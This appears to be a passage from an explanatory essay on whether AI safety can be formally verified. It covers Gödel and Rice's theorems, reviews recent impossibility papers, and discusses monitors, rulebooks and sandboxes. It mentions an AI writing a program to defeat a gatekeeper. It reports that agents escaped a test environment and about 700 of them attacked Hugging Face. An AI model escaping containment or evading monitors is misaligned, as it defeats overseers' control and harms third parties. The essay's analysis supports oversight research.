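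The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "T does not prove G". If T proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because T can verify any particular proof by calculation. This would contradict G, so a consistent T does not prove G. The argument is simple enough to carry out in T itself, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do.

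Since T cannot prove Con(T), and T proves whatever a part of it proves, no part of T can prove Con(T) either. This rules out Hilbert's plan to prove the consistency of T using only a small part of it. A proof of Con(T) that used all of T would give no reason to trust T anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

Hilbert's group believed that the formal systems of the time could express every finitary argument. If so, no finitary argument can prove those systems consistent. Gödel was cautious about this conclusion at first. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (Willard, 2018) quotes a 1931 remark in which he allowed that there might be finitary proofs that his system could not express. Logicians now generally accept that Hilbert's original programme cannot succeed.

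Willard has also built weak theories that fall outside the theorem. Theories in one family can prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product, and their rules of deduction are restricted too. Such a theory can include an axiom stating its own consistency without becoming inconsistent. The theory only assumes this axiom, so someone still has to show from outside the theory that adding it doesn't create a contradiction.

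Gödel's second theorem limits proofs of consistency, whereas a proof about a network's accuracy usually needs only elementary arithmetic. But proving that a system is accurate can sometimes require proving consistency. Suppose a theorem-proving system will eventually print every theorem of T, and an overseer wants to prove that it will never print a falsehood. That claim implies Con(T), so she cannot prove it in T, though she can still check each proof the system prints.

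### What survived

Hilbert's work on geometry in the 1890s had already produced a weaker kind of result, called *relative consistency*. If we read "point" as a pair of real numbers and "line" as an equation, every proof in geometry becomes a proof about numbers, so a contradiction in geometry would become a contradiction in analysis. A very weak theory can verify this translation, since it only involves rewriting strings of symbols. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid such results, because they still depend on trusting another theory, in this case analysis.

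In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers. He assigned each proof an *ordinal*, a generalised number that can be larger than every whole number. He showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller ordinal, and so on for ever. His remaining assumption was that no sequence of ordinals below one called ε₀ can keep decreasing for ever.

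A simple case shows why someone might accept this assumption. Order pairs of whole numbers by their first entry and, if those are equal, by their second. From (1, 0), the first step down can go to (0, n) for any n, but after that at most n steps remain. Every descent ends, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take. The ordinals below ε₀ extend this idea to much more elaborate orderings.

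Gentzen's base theory consists of very elementary arithmetic and this assumption about descents. Neither this theory nor Peano arithmetic contains the other. Gentzen's theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do, but it lacks Peano arithmetic's general rule of induction. Gentzen's theory is stronger by another measure, based on whether one theory can translate the other's theorems into its own language. An overseer who accepts Gentzen's proof has exchanged one assumption for another, and people can reasonably disagree about which is safer.

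*Conservation* results come closer to what Hilbert wanted. A strong theory is conservative over a weaker one for a class of statements if the weaker theory proves every statement in that class that the strong one proves. For example, if standard set theory proves a statement about whole numbers using the axiom of choice, it can also prove the statement without that axiom, so someone who doubts the axiom can still accept the statement. Harvey Friedman showed that a weak theory extended with a certain principle about infinite trees proves no statement of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check" that finitary arithmetic doesn't already prove.

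Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that anyone who accepts a proof in T that something checkable never happens needs to trust only that T is consistent, not that all its theorems are true. Suppose T proves that a program never performs a forbidden action, but the program does perform it on some input after some number of steps. That run is a finite calculation, so T can also prove that it happens, which makes T inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, a proof in T cannot remove the need to trust that T is consistent.

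### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem about programs follows from Alan Turing's earlier result on the *halting problem*. Suppose a program D could tell, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Then we could write a program G that takes a program's code, uses D to predict whether that program stops when run on its own code, and does the opposite. If we ran G on its own code, it would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, so D cannot exist.

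Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's output for each input, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To prove this, suppose that a program that runs for ever without giving any output lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead). Let q be a program that has the property. For any program M and input w, build a program r that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves like q. If M stops on w, r has the property. If M runs for ever, r never gives an output, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

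### All programs and one program

These theorems don't rule out certifying that a particular program is safe. In 2021, a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues received wide press coverage for arguing from similar results that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see that this program is harmless. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

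Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could build one that does not.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs by using an *invariant*, a property of the program's state. Someone has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves it, and that no violation can occur while it holds. The proof about binary addition and the argument that the corridor robot never hits a stationary obstacle both used invariants.

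Some individual programs are hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and misbehaves if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. We can also write a program that searches all the proofs in T and misbehaves if it finds a contradiction. If T is consistent, this program is safe, but T cannot prove that it is, although a stronger theory can.

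More capable provers don't remove this limit. Kang and Kim show that any automatic proof search that always stops after a computable number of attempts will fail to prove infinitely many provable statements, however good the model that suggests the proofs is. A better model will certify more programs, but its failure to find a proof is not reliable evidence that a program is unsafe.

### Accuracy, trust and one awkward question

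Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such arguments in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some of the theorems are too specific or make implicit assumptions that limit their use. The same is true of several later theorems.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can have all three properties named in the title. A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

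Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always gives an answer, and we write a program P that runs A on P's own code. If A answers that P always stops, P loops forever. Otherwise, P stops. If A is accurate, it cannot answer that P always stops, because P would then loop forever. So P does stop. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that P stops, but A can never give that answer.

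The argument depends on defining trust so that people who trust A may use "A is accurate" as a premise, which plays the same role as Con(T) in Gödel's theorem. Without that premise, they can prove only that if A is accurate, the program stops, and A could state this too without contradicting itself. Similarly, if Jones always tells the truth, other people can truthfully say "Jones will never assert this sentence" and Jones can't, but that doesn't mean they reason better than Jones.

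Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps, they construct a program that A's users can easily prove will not stop within that many steps. A has to answer "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for nearly that long. Another version replaces perfect accuracy with probabilities that are right to within 25 percentage points. They acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

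The theorem does not rule out certification. An overseer could prove that A never gives a wrong answer, and the theorem would then imply only that A has to abstain on some questions that she can answer.

### Attacks and complexity

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST publicised a mathematical proof that it said extends Gödel's logic to AI and supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). The proof is probably by Apostol Vassilev, a NIST researcher. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no robust set of guardrails can enforce a policy against adversarial prompts. These guardrails include cleaning the training data, tuning the model and adding safety classifiers. He starts from Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's theorem, in which every checker misses some truth.

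Gödel's theorem doesn't by itself justify the argument's crucial step, from truths that a checker cannot prove to attacks that a guardrail cannot stop. A filter can refuse any prompt it cannot clear, and a filter that refuses everything stops every attack. Incompleteness alone can show at most that a filter which never lets an attack through must also refuse some harmless prompts. To conclude that some attack will always succeed, one must also require the guardrails to let legitimate requests through. Developers do need that, but the result is then about a trade-off between safety and usefulness. NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating is sensible in any case, because attackers keep finding new prompts.

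Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev's work as an inspiration and also builds on Chaitin. If we take all the programs that print a string x and measure the shortest one in bits, we get the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x). A million zeros have a low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan writes each use of an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy, and writes P(x) for the claim that the output obeys the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list, T proves no statement of the form

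P(x) and K(x) > n

when n is large enough. Otherwise, a short program could search through T's proofs for the first such statement and print its x. That program contains only a fixed set of instructions and the digits of n, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But it prints x, which supposedly has no program that short.

This proof is correct, but it doesn't use P(x). It shows only that T cannot prove that a string is very complex. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant strings above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. If the policy requires the string to end in 0, half of all strings comply, which satisfies the paper's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. Anyone can certify each of them by looking at the last digit, however complex the rest of the string is. The paper recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, which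 is good advice. But if its conclusion were right, some of those proofs could not exist either, because they also have to be valid in some fixed system.

### Supervisors and rulebooks

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim about AGI, which it defines as a system that can carry out any computation and keep modifying itself. The paper uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. It then argues that a supervisor cannot solve this problem, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI and so needs its own supervisor. It also claims that any verification scheme that has limited resources and never rejects correct evidence can be evaded forever.

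The argument about supervisors assumes that a supervisor must be as general as the system it audits. That would be true of a supervisor that had to predict everything the system might do, but many useful supervisors don't have to. The person who multiplies 83 by 97 has far less knowledge than the machine whose answer she is checking. The safety rules for the corridor robots apply to every list of numbers that the large controller could send, so the controller could rewrite itself every night without affecting the rules. An overseer can also refuse every modification that comes without a proof. She would then reject some harmless changes, which would be acceptable for many purposes, although Gumbau Mezquita counts schemes that reject correct evidence as failures. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes in the paper that one fixed, finite system can be verified at a given moment.

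Pérez-Acle's paper, from November 2026, states its conditions more clearly. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. A *rulebook* is a finite rule that covers a program only if there is a certificate for it, which a procedure that always stops can check. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements:

| Requirement | Can certificates identify every violation? | Can certificates identify every compliant program? |
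|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

In the first row, a certificate of violation is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden action, and the gatekeeper can check it by running the program for that many steps. Checkable certificates of safety cannot cover every safe program. For any program M, someone can write a program that runs M and performs the forbidden action only if M stops, so the new program is safe if M runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, searching for a certificate of either safety or violation would eventually show whether M stops, which would solve the halting problem.

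Pérez-Acle also shows that a sound rulebook can fail to certify a safe program that isn't much longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle constructs such programs for four simple rulebooks, and each program is less than 1,000 characters longer than its rulebook.

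The result depends on requiring the rulebook to cover *every* safe program. A gatekeeper needs only a list that includes all the programs it must allow and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs with up to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching the first 8 steps missed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe programs, depending on program length, but watching 128 steps missed none, excluding programs that Pérez-Acle could not classify. The difficult cases are therefore rare among random programs, although an AI could write one deliberately to defeat the gatekeeper.

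### A fixed network with finitely many inputs

These arguments don't rule out certifying a fixed network with a finite set of inputs, since a computer could in principle check it on every input. But this would usually take far too long. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, which would take more than 10²⁸ years to check at a trillion a second. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A proof can be much shorter than an exhaustive check, as the work on picking the largest of four numbers showed, but NP-completeness suggests that no method is quick for every network.

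Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verification procedure can be sound, accept every aligned system and run quickly at the same time. Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision, so for these models the argument relies on the difficulty of verifying ReLU networks.

Agarwal's second argument is weaker. It uses a classifier that outputs 1 when x is above a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Any finite set of test inputs may have none between 0.04 and 0.06, in which case it can't distinguish a classifier with a threshold of 0.04 from one with a threshold of 0.06. But this assumes that the verifier has access only to outputs. The paper's own definition gives it the system itself, so it could read θ and check whether it is at most 0.05.

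The other results need at least one thing that a fixed network with finitely many inputs doesn't have:

| Result | What has no limit | What has to be right in every case |
|---|---|---|
| Panigrahy and Sharan | The programs the system judges, including ones that run it | The system has to solve whatever its users can prove |
| Vassilev | The prompts an attacker may try | The guardrails have to withstand every attack |
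| Hasan | The complexity of the strings | One theory has to certify them all |
| Gumbau Mezquita | Inputs and self-modification, or the range of finite machines | One verifier has to judge every system |
| Pérez-Acle | The programs an agent may write, and their running time | The rulebook has to cover every safe program |

A different limit does apply to fixed networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain flaws in them.

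### Agents with tools and memory

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and outputs one token is a fixed network. But an agent that runs the model repeatedly, stores notes in files and executes code it has written could carry out any computation, given unlimited storage and time. Whether it will ever email a customer's data to a stranger could then depend on a question as hard as Goldbach's conjecture.

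Real agents have limited storage. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it stops or repeats a state. But Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right about such programs must take roughly 2ᵐ steps on some of them, and m is about eight billion for one gigabyte of memory. The checker also needs about as much memory as the programs it judges, so an overseer with much less memory than the agent cannot always give the right verdict. The overseer can still answer "don't know" and refuse to run the program, or check a proof that comes with it.

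A time limit also makes the question decidable. But a checker that always correctly predicts what a program will do in its first hour must, in the worst case, take about as long as running the program for that hour. The overseer might as well run the program in an isolated environment and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

Isolation needs its own guarantee, though. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment through its package registry, which had limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim observe that a monitor blocks only what passes through it, so the overseer has to show that every way out passes through the monitor. She can check each way out if she can list them all, but she also has to be sure the list matches the real system. OpenAI had tested the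 environment, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Systems built to be provable

The best reply to the impossibility arguments is that engineers can choose to build programs they can prove things about, instead of looking for proofs about arbitrary ones. Kang and Kim recommend designing any system that contains an agent so that it is proven safe before deployment. Linux already does something similar with eBPF programs, small extensions that it loads only if a built-in verifier can show they are safe. The verifier rejects some safe extensions, and programmers have to write theirs in a form it can check.

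The wording of a requirement also affects whether it can be certified. No finite record of a run can establish that an agent will never leak a file, but a short record can establish that it called an audit program before its first write. Pérez-Acle recommends the second kind of requirement where possible. Such requirements are easier to certify but guarantee less, because an agent could call the audit program and then leak the file.

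For large learned systems, this reply is still mostly a proposal. Engineers can put a small, provable component around a network, as with the robots, or accept only programs that come with proofs. But nobody knows how to train a general-purpose language model so that a proof of its good behaviour exists. CSER concedes a similar point and adds that a system whose behaviour is predictable in principle may still be too complex to predict in practice.
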